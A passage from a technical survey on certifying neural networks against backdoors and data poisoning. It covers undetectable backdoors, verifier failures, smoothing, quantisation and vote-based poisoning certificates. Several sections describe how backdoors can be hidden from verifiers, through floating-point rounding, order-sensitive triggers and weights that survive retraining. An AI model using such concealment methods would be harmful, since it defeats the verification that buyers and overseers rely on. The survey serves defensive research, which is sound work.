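The theorem rules out useful sound verifiers for networks from Train. It still allows a program that always returns "unknown", which is sound and satisfies all four steps. Allowing a small risk of error does not help much. If a statistical certificate like Pham and Sun's has a 1% risk of wrong acceptance, a backdoored network has at most a 1% chance of passing, and an honest network's chance can be only negligibly higher.

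The honest networks may still be free of triggers, in which case the certificate would be true but no efficient verifier could establish it. A complete verifier with exponential running time could, because step 3 does not apply to it.

Suppose a backdoor is statistically undetectable, so that the distributions of honest and backdoored networks are within total variation distance ε. Then any flaw that every backdoored network has is also present in an honest network with probability at least 1 − ε. Bogdanov and colleagues note that honestly trained networks under their constraints have pairs of inputs with almost identical outputs, so a verifier would be right to refuse to certify that no such pairs exist. Only computational undetectability can force a verifier to refuse to certify networks that don't have the flaw.

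### Which certificates the argument leaves standing

Pham and Sun certified several small digit classifiers, but only against triggers that are small patches. Their results do not conflict with any of these theorems, because Step 2 requires the certificate's class to contain the hidden trigger. The black-box backdoor changes each input differently, and the white-box backdoors make a fixed change to values scattered across the input, so their certificates cover neither.

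A certificate against all shared changes up to some size, like those of Zeng and colleagues, has the right form to cover a fixed change, but its size limit must be large enough to include that change. In the Fourier-feature theorem, the changes to the affected values have a root-mean-square size of 2. If pixels must stay between 0 and 1, such a change takes the image out of range, unless the network rescales its inputs before the random layer. The argument therefore might not apply to a certificate limited to valid images.

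Step 4 limits the conclusion to particular training procedures. Most image classifiers learn the weights of all their layers by gradient descent, which the 2022 white-box theorems do not cover. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor in the initial random weights could survive later training.

Later results cover more kinds of models. Bogdanov and colleagues mention a 2024 extension to a class of deeper networks and language models, but it requires even the models without a backdoor to contain deliberately scrambled circuits. They also mention a 2026 result on computational undetectability for pre-trained image classifiers.

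The theorems also describe what happens as n grows and give no figure for a network of a particular size. An exponential-time search can still finish on a small network, as it did for Katz and colleagues.

Whether a backdoor can be hidden also depends on the attacker's access. The white-box backdoors require control over the random numbers used in training, which a supplier has but a stranger who contributes data does not. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on some number of these examples teaches the network to recognise triggers, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and obtain a network that recognises them equally well. Poisoned labels therefore cannot plant a rule for recognising triggers that is too hard for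 anyone to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was cryptographically hard to recover, the attack and the reconstruction both stayed at chance level.

The result is of limited help to a buyer because the defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, which usually become available only after an attack. It also concerns reconstructing the rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that a backdoor exists, so a poisoned network might still be hard to recognise.

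### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Retraining every network as a precaution would not always protect a buyer who cannot detect backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network has an equivalent of similar size, with one extra layer, that gradient descent leaves unchanged whatever the training objective. A backdoor in such a network would survive retraining, although the buyer would notice that training had no effect.

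They also analyse smoothing, which evaluates the network at many noisy copies of an input and averages the results. For a network with outputs between −1 and 1 and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the smoothed version h* satisfies

|h*(x) − h*(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − y‖.

This holds for every network, even a malicious one, so a small enough trigger can barely change the output. Accuracy falls, but if the correct output changes by at most L per unit of distance and the inputs are spread evenly over some region, the average error rises by at most 2Lσ√d.

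For visible patches, the bound is too weak to be useful. Turning nine black pixels white moves a digit image by a distance of 3. σ must then be at least 46 for the bound to guarantee that the output changes by no more than a quarter. Pixel values range only from 0 to 1, so noise of that size would erase the digit. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knows σ can prepare a trigger that makes larger changes.

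*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out another weakness of smoothing. An attacker who cares about one input can corrupt the network's answers throughout the neighbourhood around it. The noisy copies of that input then all get the wrong answer, and so does their average. The bound still holds, because it only guarantees that nearby inputs get similar outputs.

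Their own method does not examine the neighbourhood. They illustrate it with a program that adds numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, they pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and use it again to add the two results. The u cancels, so the answer is correct if all three calls are, which happens about 61% of the time if the errors are independent. Repeating this with fresh values of u and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely. This works without identifying which inputs the program gets wrong.

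For a network, the method replaces the suspicious input with several random inputs, each of which looks ordinary on its own. It combines the network's answers to these inputs into a prediction for the original one. A backdoor that leaves the network accurate on ordinary inputs can affect only a few of these answers.

The guarantee does not depend on where the network came from. Whether or not the network had a backdoor, the output is essentially the same as that of a clean model drawn independently of the network. The method only needs to query the network, so hiding the backdoor in the weights does not help the attacker.

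Combining the answers requires a known relation between the correct labels of different inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove their guarantee for three cases:

- When the correct labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function of yes-or-no inputs, the method produces a complete clean model. Examples include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs.
- When the labels are close to a linear function of real-valued inputs, it cleans one prediction at a time, up to a small error.
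- When they are close to a polynomial, it also works one prediction at a time.

They also show that no such method can work for every distribution of data, and they describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work in practice. Nobody has shown that the correct labels of photographs fit any of the three cases.

### When learning makes defence possible

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, 2024) treats defence as a game between an attacker and a defender. As Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe it, the attacker chooses the distribution of inputs and a correct labelling function f from a known class. The defender receives a backdoored function f′ that differs from f on at most a small share ε of inputs. The defender can inspect f′ and draw random inputs labelled by it, but never sees labels from f. The defender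 must then correctly label an input x* that is chosen at random rather than by the attacker.

If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from random examples, the defender can win. Suppose learning takes 1,000 examples and ε is one in a million. The chance that any example falls on an altered input is at most 0.1%. If none does, all the labels are correct, and the learned function will very probably give the right answer for x*. The defender can compare that answer with f′(x*), and a disagreement suggests a trigger.

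This defence amounts to training a new network on labels from the suspect one. Its guarantee also requires x* to be random, so it does not cover a white square that an attacker deliberately puts in a corner.

The learning condition also excludes many large classes of functions. Kaneko notes that classes that contain one-way functions cannot be learned efficiently, and that Christiano and colleagues obtain backdoors with no defence when the attacker chooses the function directly. A useful guarantee of this kind therefore needs a restricted class of functions, and it is not obvious which restrictions a practical image classifier would satisfy.

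### Training that leaves evidence

The refusal argument assumes that the verifier sees only the finished network, but a supplier can provide more. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that suppliers could use cryptographic proofs to show that they ran an agreed training algorithm on agreed data. The white-box backdoors in their paper can be planted by altering only the random numbers used in training, so such a proof must cover those numbers too. The buyer could supply them, the supplier could prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers could generate them jointly, provided that at least one server is honest.

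This proof would guarantee that the network came from the honest procedure, but not that it has no triggers, since Tao and colleagues found many triggers in networks that nobody had tampered with. Producing the proof takes the supplier much more work than training alone. The buyer also has to specify the procedure, so the approach suits a buyer who rents computing power better than one who pays for expertise.

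If an efficient, sound verifier certifies a reasonable share of the honest networks from a training procedure, then that procedure cannot have a white-box undetectable backdoor with triggers in the certified class. The verifier would refuse every network with such a backdoor, which would distinguish those networks from the honest ones. This helps buyers who ask for a network trained to be easy to verify.

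Goldwasser and colleagues describe undetectable backdoors as a significant obstacle to certifying robustness, even for training methods not yet invented. Their theorem supports this for a tester who can only query the network. A verifier that reads the weights faces the obstacle only where a white-box undetectable backdoor exists, and certified training can rule out such a backdoor for the triggers its certificates cover. The supplier could still hide a backdoor triggered by larger or different kinds of changes to the input.

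## Does a proof still hold for the network that is actually run?

A certificate that is correct for a network as a mathematical function can fail for the program that computes it. Most verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, Marabou and nnenum, assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. The 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits and the 64-bit format keeps 53.

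### The same sum in two orders

Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, give an example with the numbers 10²⁰, 2020 and −10²⁰. Near 10²⁰, neighbouring 64-bit numbers are 16,384 apart, so adding 2020 and rounding to the nearest one gives 10²⁰ again. Therefore

- (10²⁰ + 2020) − 10²⁰ = 0
- (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 2020 = 2020

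A unit in a digit classifier may add up 784 products. The order of addition depends on the software library, the processor and the number of images in a batch, and on parallel hardware it can vary from run to run. In an ordinary network, two orders give almost the same scores after rounding, but the label depends only on which score is highest. If "7" leads "1" by 0.000001 and changing the order shifts the scores by 0.000002, one order can give "7" and the other "1".

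Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, adjusted the brightness of an image until MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, could only just prove the network robust on it. They then searched the allowed changes to that image and found versions that the running network mislabelled, for several CPU and GPU implementations in the PyTorch software library.

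Rounding error matters little for certificates of honestly trained networks. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested certificates that a certifier using exact arithmetic issued for three image classifiers. All three had false certificates, but only for pairs of images at most about 0.000002 apart. A search over the test images found none at the distances normally used for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3.

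An attacker who chooses the weights can make rounding matter much more. Murray altered the digit classifier so that its rounding errors grew about a millionfold, while its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and the search refuted 24 of those certificates. For similarly altered classifiers of clothing and small photographs, it refuted 204 and 370 certificates respectively.

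### Backdoors that rounding hides

Zombori and colleagues appear to have been the first to exploit rounding to hide a planted backdoor from a complete verifier. They added the backdoor to a digit classifier. Its trigger raises the brightness of the top left pixel, which is black in every MNIST image, above 0.05. The verifier, MIPVerify, gave the same results for the altered network as for the original, although the trigger worked when the network ran. The underlying trick fooled MIPVerify with each of three solvers, including Gurobi, which Pham and Sun also use.

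The verifier missed the backdoor because of errors in its arithmetic. The network has the backdoor in exact arithmetic too, so a verifier that calculated exactly would have found it. Zombori and colleagues suggest adding very small random changes to the weights to defend against this attack, but they expect that other numerical attacks are possible.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász and colleagues showed that exact calculation is not enough to ensure that a proof holds for the deployed network. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output, and practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed program can produce. They built five altered versions of a digit classifier, two that react to the precision of the arithmetic and three that react to the order of additions. These are backdoors in a broader sense, because the trigger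 is the computing environment rather than a mark on the image. Accuracy was 98.11% in normal operation and 0.11% when the backdoor was active.

Szász and colleagues ran the three order-sensitive networks in all eight combinations of two software libraries, CPU or GPU, and batches of one or ten images. The first network failed in five of them. With PyTorch on a GPU, it was almost always wrong on batches of one but had normal accuracy on batches of ten. The second network failed in one combination and the third in none.

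Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers on the networks, in ten configurations: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. All ten configurations detected the backdoor in the first order-sensitive network. Only four detected the one in the second, which the researchers attribute to luck. All ten missed the backdoor in the third, and each also missed a backdoor that reacts to precision.

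Whether missing the third backdoor counts as a failure is debatable, since it never became active in any tested environment. But a certificate that covers every possible order would have to rule it out. The second and third networks behave normally in exact arithmetic, so a proof of their robustness can be correct without describing the running program. An attacker could use the same approach to give a network a white-square trigger that works on the buyer's GPU but does not exist in exact arithmetic.

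### Bounds that allow for rounding

Outward rounding removes errors in the verifier's own arithmetic. When a bound cannot be stored exactly, the verifier rounds a lower bound down and an upper bound up. In the example, 10²⁰ + 2020 becomes the interval from 10²⁰ to 10²⁰ + 16,384, and subtracting 10²⁰ leaves [0, 16,384]. This interval contains both the exact answer, 2020, and the 0 that a computer gets by adding in that order.

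If the verifier computes 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ first, it gets the interval [2020, 2020], which is correct for exact arithmetic but excludes the 0 that floating-point arithmetic can give in another order. Outward rounding therefore covers the deployed program only if the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules, or an order that happens to give wide enough bounds. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard.

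Murray avoids that search with a bound that holds for every order. If a unit adds n products wⱼzⱼ and nothing overflows, its rounding error is at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × Σⱼ |wⱼzⱼ|,

plus a tiny term for numbers very close to zero. Here u is 2⁻²⁴ in the 32-bit format and 2⁻⁵³ in the 64-bit format. For the three numbers in the example, the bound is about 67,000, which covers both answers but says little about either. For 784 products in 32-bit arithmetic, the factor in front of the sum is only about 0.00005.

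Murray adds up these errors through the layers and certifies an image if

margin − L × ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

The margin is the predicted label's score minus a rival's, ε is how far the image may change, and L is the fastest rate at which the margin can change with distance. E₁ accounts for rounding on the original image, and E₂ for rounding on every allowed alteration. Without E₁ and E₂, this is the usual check for exact arithmetic.

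The table gives the percentage of test images that were both certified and correctly classified. GPUPoly is a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors that also accounts for rounding. Murray tested it against a smaller set of changes, so the comparison is between columns for the same tool.

| Images | Murray, exact | Murray, 32-bit | GPUPoly, exact | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.40 | 95.17 | 97.09 | 90.46 |
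| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.54 | 78.47 | 49.43 | 0.02 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 35.95 | 16.96 | 41.26 | 0.02 |
| Letters and digits, 62 labels | 75.37 | 74.54 | 74.46 | 0.00 |
| Letters and digits, 47 labels | 71.25 | 68.33 | 54.54 | 0.00 |

Measuring the network's rounding errors with a 64-bit copy before deployment raised the figure for photographs from 16.96% to 27.52%. When the deployed network used 64-bit arithmetic, neither tool lost any certificates by allowing for rounding. When it used 16-bit arithmetic, neither tool certified any images.

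Murray's certifier also rejected every false certificate from the earlier experiments. It accounts for rounding in both the network and its own calculations, but not for hardware-specific routines that depart from standard arithmetic. A bound that holds for every order of operations may not hold for a different algorithm. For example, one of the GPU implementations Jia and Rinard tested used the Winograd method, which computes a convolution with a different formula and has larger rounding errors.

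Worst-case bounds are often far too loose for ordinary networks. *TAO* (2025), which presents a method for checking results computed on other people's machines, reports that observed differences between devices are often orders of magnitude smaller than these bounds. A certificate still cannot rely on typical differences, because an attacker can choose weights that produce unusually large ones.

The same approach could work for patch triggers. Pham and Sun's constraints could be loosened to allow for rounding, so that they also accept patches that leave the target's score below the highest score by no more than the rounding bound. If the loosened constraints for K images still have no common solution, no patch at that position works on all K images, whatever order the network's additions are done in.

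### Checking the program itself

A verifier can instead analyse the network's program code, including every rounding step. The proof then needs no safety margin for the difference between exact and rounded arithmetic, provided the compiler and processor behave as modelled. This analysis can also reveal faults that do not appear in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that SoftSign, a function used in place of ReLU, never decreases as its input increases in exact arithmetic, but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic.

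Accounting for rounding takes a lot of computation because each rounding step is another non-linear operation to analyse. Murray notes that the largest networks in this benchmark have 170,000 parameters and that the software verifiers solved few of its problems.

In theory, finite precision does not necessarily make verification harder. In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) proved that one version of the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Alsmann and colleagues proved that this version is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers and for floating-point numbers with a fixed-width exponent.

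Their result assumes that the number format is part of the problem's input and that the property refers to individual bits of the network's inputs and outputs. The format matters because a short description can specify an enormous number of bits. If the network is already in its final format, or the property consists only of linear inequalities, the problem remains NP-complete. A buyer who checks a finished network against a patch on one image therefore faces the easier, NP-complete problem.

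### Proofs that another program can check

A mature verifier is a large program written for speed, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls verifying one directly "close to infeasible". The verifier can instead produce a proof that a much simpler program checks. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) that it is then enough to verify the checker.

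For the one-pixel example in the first section, the proof would have two cases, one on either side of t = 0.2. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover the whole range and that no attack is possible in either. It can do both in exact arithmetic.

In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) combine Marabou with a satisfiability solver and write the proofs in a standard format for an independent checker. Their tool produced valid proofs in the vast majority of tests, but they report that only a handful of verifiers produce proofs. One obstacle is the size of the proofs, because verifiers record many intermediate results. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows how to remove the ones that the final proof does not need. A Pham and Sun certificate for one target label would require at least 64,220 such proofs.

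Checkable proofs protect against programming and rounding errors in the verifier. They would have exposed MIPVerify's mistake in 2021, because a false statement has no valid proof. But proofs about exact arithmetic would not have helped with the second and third of Szász and colleagues' order-sensitive networks, because those networks do behave normally in exact arithmetic.

### Naming the software and hardware

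A certificate can also be limited to one environment, specified by its processor, software versions, precision, batch size and order of operations. If that environment always computes the same way, a verifier can follow each step with outward rounding, and the bounds will cover the deployed output. Fixing the order of operations removes uncertainty about it, but the buyer may have to give up faster parallel routines. A software update, or even a different batch size, could invalidate the certificate.

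Integer arithmetic is less sensitive to the environment, because integers have the same sum in any order unless the total overflows. Jia and Rinard recommend using it in networks to avoid floating-point problems. The verifier still has to model the rounding that turns the network's values into integers.

### Changes made after verification

Quantising a network stores its weights with fewer bits, which changes the function it computes, even in exact arithmetic. In the two-pixel network from the first section, the rival score of 0.6 is high enough to rule out a shared trigger. If a coarse number format turned 0.6 into 0.4, setting t to 0.5 would give both images a target score of 0.5, which is above the rival score, so the quantised network would have a trigger that the original did not.

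People often run language models from quantised files made by someone other than the original developer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 popular repositories of such files, and none recorded the compiler, processor type and floating-point settings used to make them. In a trial with four repositories, the published details were not enough to rebuild any file in a common 4-bit format. After they supplied a compiler setting and, for some models, the exact quantisation recipe, seven of eight quantised files matched bit for bit on one type of processor and five of eight on another.

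If quantising the stated weights again reproduces the quantised file exactly, the file came from those weights, but quantising may still have broken a property proved for them. Liu and Tsai exclude attacks in which the original weights are malicious and the quantisation is honest, because quantising those weights again would reproduce the harmful file exactly.

A proof can carry over if the change is small enough. Suppose that, for every patch, the original network scores another label at least m above the target on at least one patched image. If quantising shifts no score on these images by more than d, that label still leads by at least m − 2d, so the proof still holds when m is greater than 2d. Murray cites methods that bound the difference between a network and its quantised version, but they assume exact arithmetic for both, so the buyer still needs a separate allowance for rounding.

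If the margin is too small, the verifier has to check the new network. *MUC-G4* (2025) reuses parts of the original proof search after quantising or pruning (removing weights or units). Compiling can also invalidate a proof about a particular program by changing the order of operations or replacing one algorithm with another.

Fine-tuning trains the weights further, and ordinary training does nothing to keep the change in scores within a chosen bound d. A certificate for every set of weights near the original would cover light fine-tuning, but verifying a network with uncertain weights is harder. It is usually simpler to fine-tune and quantise first, then verify the version that will be deployed.

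## Can the training process be certified instead?

The first section mentioned a guarantee about training, for buyers who train a network on other people's data. To state it exactly, let T be the training set, and let label(T, x) be the label that a network trained on T gives to an input x. A poisoning certificate of size r for x states that

for every training set T′ that differs from T in at most r examples: label(T′, x) = label(T, x).

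The certificate still applies when the buyer holds only data that an attacker may already have altered, as is usually the case, because the relation between T and T′ is symmetric. If the clean training set differs from the buyer's in at most r examples, x gets the label it would have had without the attack. The buyer doesn't have to find the altered examples or describe a trigger.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

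Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain such certificates by counting votes. They split the training data into k parts, train a separate network on each part, and give an input x the label with the most votes. Each training example affects only one network, so altering it can change at most one vote.

Suppose 50 sub-models vote 35 to 15 for "stop sign" over "speed limit". The attacker does best by turning votes for the winner into votes for the runner-up, and each such change cuts the lead by two. Nine altered examples can at worst make the result 26 to 24, so "stop sign" still wins. Ten can produce a tie at 25 votes each. In general, a lead of n₁ votes to n₂ gives a certificate of size

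r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋,

where t is 1 if the tie-breaking rule favours the runner-up and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down. With more than two labels, r is the smallest value over all the rivals.

The figure of nine assumes that an altered example stays in its part, for instance because it is assigned by a record number that the attacker can't change. Levine and Feizi instead add up an image's pixel values and assign the image by the remainder when that sum is divided by k. Adding or deleting one image never moves another under this rule, but an altered image may move to a different part, which can change two votes. They therefore count an alteration as one deletion and one insertion, so the 35 to 15 vote withstands nine insertions or deletions but only four alterations.

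The same choice arises for other kinds of data. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) assigns each link in a graph to exactly one part, based on the features of the two nodes it joins. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies voting to generated text.

An untouched part must also produce the same sub-model every time, or its vote could change by chance. To ensure this, Levine and Feizi sort the examples before training and fix the random seed. Their 2020 results show the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. The third column of the table gives the number of insertions and deletions for which they could certify the correct label on half of the test images.

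| Images | Parts | Insertions or deletions | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one sub-model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% | 76.97% |
| Digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% | 49.54% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 9 | 70.16% | 56.39% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 5 | 55.65% | 35.17% |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.20% | 73.94% |
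| German traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 55.90% | 35.64% |

More parts allow a larger lead, but each sub-model then learns from fewer examples and makes more mistakes. For photographs and traffic signs, the added mistakes soon outweigh the benefit of a larger lead. Even the best digit result covers only 254 altered images out of 60,000, or about 0.4%, and the buyer has to run 3,000 networks for every prediction.

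The white-square attack from the first section altered a fifth of the digits, or 12,000 images. A guarantee covering that many would take more than 24,000 sub-models, each trained on only two or three images. A better way to combine the votes may not help much. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), voting over parts is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the paper's conjecture is true and the sub-models learn from as few examples as possible.

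The guarantee can be improved because the vote count assumes that a single altered example always flips its sub-model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many false labels each sub-model can withstand. If each of the 35 sub-models in the example withstood two, a tie would take 30 false labels rather than ten. The paper finds that, when sub-models are robust, splitting the training data into a few large parts can give stronger guarantees than splitting it into many small ones. Its calculation is exact only for sufficiently wide networks, and it covers only false labels.

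Levine and Feizi also have a stronger certificate for attackers who can alter labels but not images. Because the images are unaltered, every sub-model can learn visual features from all of them. With CIFAR-10 split into 1,000 parts, the certificate guaranteed the predictions for half of the test images against 392 false labels, with an accuracy of 89.02%. It doesn't cover the white-square attack, which alters images as well.

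### Adding noise to the training data

Smoothing, which averages a network's answers over noisy copies of an input, also works for training. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) treats training and prediction as one function that takes a training set and a test input and returns a label. The method adds random noise to the function's input, records the label, and repeats this many times. The most frequent label is the final answer. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's changes, clean and poisoned data produce almost the same mix of noisy datasets, and therefore almost the same mix of labels.

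Wang and colleagues concluded that the approach was feasible in theory but that existing smoothing methods had limited effectiveness. Pham and Sun cite the approach's "huge cost in terms of model accuracy" as a reason to verify finished networks instead.

Weber and colleagues developed the idea further in *RAB* (2020), which trains one classifier on each of many noisy copies of the whole training set. *Backdoor Learning* (2020), a survey, reports that they had found the direct approach unable to give high bounds and therefore compared different kinds of noise. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ and two possible labels, a label with a share p of the votes is safe if the attacker's total change is smaller than

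σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The total change is a distance measured over every pixel of every training image. If the attacker moves each of m images by a distance ε, the total is ε√m.

The white square moves an image by a distance of 3, so painting it on 100 images gives a total distance of 30. Even if 99% of the classifiers agree, σ must be at least 12.9 to cover that distance, which is enough noise to erase the digits. Levine and Feizi report that this method's largest certified distance on 13,007 images of 1s and 7s was 2, which is less than the change from painting the square on a single image.

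Bagging trains many networks on small random samples of the data and takes a vote. If little of the data is poisoned, most samples contain none of it. Suppose an attacker has altered 60 of 60,000 images and each sample contains 100 images. A sample then misses all the altered images with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%. The attack can change at most 9.5% of the votes, so it can't overturn a label that leads by more than 19 percentage points. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) shows that ordinary bagging provides certificates of this kind.

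Partitioning the training data gives a fixed number of sub-models, and it is feasible to train them all. Bagging has far too many possible random samples to train a network on each, so it estimates the vote shares from the networks it does train. Its certificates therefore have a small probability of error.

### Bounding the weights that poisoning could reach

Voting and smoothing require many networks. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) analyses the training of a single network. For each weight, it computes an interval containing every value the weight could have reached under any allowed poisoning.

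Training proceeds in batches. Each example in a batch has a gradient, which gives the direction in which changing the weights would increase the error on that example. The training step moves the weights the opposite way, by the average gradient times a number called the learning rate. The analysis starts with a single known value for each weight and repeats the following steps for every batch:

1. Bound each unaltered example's gradient over all weights in the current intervals.
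2. Bound the gradient each example could have if the attacker altered it.
3. For each weight, assume that the attacker altered the n examples that can move it furthest.
4. Widen the weight's interval to include every step that these bounds allow.

Suppose training limits every gradient to between −1 and 1, each batch contains 100 examples, the attacker controls two of them, and the learning rate is 0.1. Each altered example can change the sum of the gradients by at most 2, so the two together can change the average by 0.04 and the weight by 0.004 in either direction. After 100 batches, the change can reach 0.4. The interval also grows because unaltered examples have different gradients at different weights, and the analysis now has only a range for the weights.

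At the end, linear or interval bounds determine whether x gets the same label for every combination of weights in the intervals. This is sound but can be very loose, because step 3 picks the worst examples separately for each weight, although no single attack could be the worst for all of them. The number n also applies to each batch, so a certificate for r altered examples in the whole dataset needs n = r, since all of them could be in one batch. The analysis then allows for r altered examples in every batch.

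The computation typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. However, when Sosnin and colleagues compared methods on digits with false labels, they found no setting in which theirs certified more than splitting the data into 3,000 parts did. They obtained useful bounds mainly with large batches, short training and two labels. In a test on retinal scans, they retrained only the last layers of a network to recognise a further abnormality. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the network's accuracy before retraining until about 600 of the 3,000 new scans in each batch had false labels.

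Later work tightens or extends these bounds. *FullCert* (2024) certifies training and prediction together. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) replaces some of the interval bounds with tighter ones from mixed-integer programming. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) encodes all the training steps and the final test as a single optimisation problem. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues describe this as the first sound and complete method for certifying training by gradient descent, but so far it has given exact certificates only for small linear models.

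### Covering the trigger as well as the training data

A poisoning certificate compares the labels that one input gets from networks trained on two different training sets. If the input carries a trigger, the certificate means that poisoning has not changed the label of the triggered image. A network trained on clean data might still have given that image the attacker's label. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states the missing assumption that the trigger would fail on a network trained without poison. The natural triggers that Tao and colleagues found make that assumption hard to take for granted.

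A joint certificate covers changes to both the training data and the test input. With D(x) again standing for the allowed altered versions of x, it states that

for every T′ that differs from T in at most r examples, and every x′ in D(x): label(T′, x′) = label(T, x).

Here the attacker may choose a different x′ for each image, so the certificate also covers input-specific triggers within D(x).

A method called PECAN obtains such a certificate by combining a partition with a robustness verifier. Suppose that, of the 35 sub-models that vote "stop sign", the verifier proves that 30 keep this label for every allowed trigger. In the worst case, the trigger switches the other five votes, making the count 30 to 20. Four altered training examples can then reduce the count to 26 to 24, and a fifth can produce a tie. The certificate therefore covers four altered examples when it also covers the trigger,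 compared with nine when it does not.

Saxena and colleagues, in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026), add noise to the test input instead of using a verifier. If the trigger can change the share of noisy copies that get any label by at most d, then r altered examples among N parts and the trigger together can change a label's share of the votes by at most

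r/N + (1 − r/N) × d.

The first term covers the sub-models that the attacker has poisoned, which could give any answer. The second covers the effect of the trigger on the rest. The winning label is safe if its lead is more than twice this total. With 50 parts, a split of 70% to 30% and d = 0.1, the label is safe against up to five altered examples. Without a trigger, d is 0 and the limit is nine, as before.

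To keep d at 0.1, the noise must have a standard deviation about four times the distance the trigger moves the image. For the white square, that is about 12, which would again erase the digit. In their experiment on digits with altered training images, Saxena and colleagues allowed test images to change by a distance of 0.2, equivalent to changing one pixel's brightness by a fifth of its range.

BagFlip (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) combines bagging with noise that randomly replaces pixel values and labels. It measures a change by the number of altered pixels, so a nine-pixel square counts as nine changes whatever its brightness. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) treats BagFlip, RAB and plain bagging as special cases of one method and reproduces BagFlip's certificates exactly. The method can combine random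 samples of the training data with several kinds of noise on training images, labels and the test input.

The advantage over noise alone is large. Suppose that 65 of 13,007 training images are altered, that each has moved by a distance of 1, and that the trigger moves the test image by the same distance. If a sample contains s altered images, noise with standard deviation σ limits the change in any label's share to

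2Φ(√(s + 1)/(2σ)) − 1.

With σ = 1 and no sampling, s is 65 and the limit is 0.99995, which guarantees almost nothing. In random samples of 50 images, s is usually 0 or 1, and the average limit is 0.42. With only two labels, a label that gets more than 92% of the votes is then safe. Rose and Oprea also use other measures of the difference between two distributions, which can give stronger certificates than this simple bound.

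In a test on images of 1s and 7s, the attacker could alter images but not their labels, with distances of up to 1 for both the training images and the trigger. When 2% of the training set was poisoned, the method certified the correct label for more than 45% of test images, whereas RAB could certify almost nothing once poisoning exceeded 0.5%. This is a clear improvement, but a program that always answered "1" would be right on about half of these images, and no poisoning could affect it. The method also required training 10,000 networks for digits and 1,000 for small photographs.

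Visible patches remain difficult to certify against. In Rose and Oprea's tests on digits without a trigger, adding noise to the training images certified much more than plain bagging when each altered image moved by a distance of 1. This advantage had nearly disappeared at a distance of 2, and the white square moves an image further than that.

The reachable-weight method can also cover a trigger, by bounding the output over both the reachable weights and the altered test inputs. In the test on retinal scans, allowing each pixel to change by 0.009 reduced certified accuracy to below 50%, even without poisoning. Sosnin and colleagues consider the network highly vulnerable to such changes, but note that a tighter verifier could certify more.

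### What the buyer has to know and control

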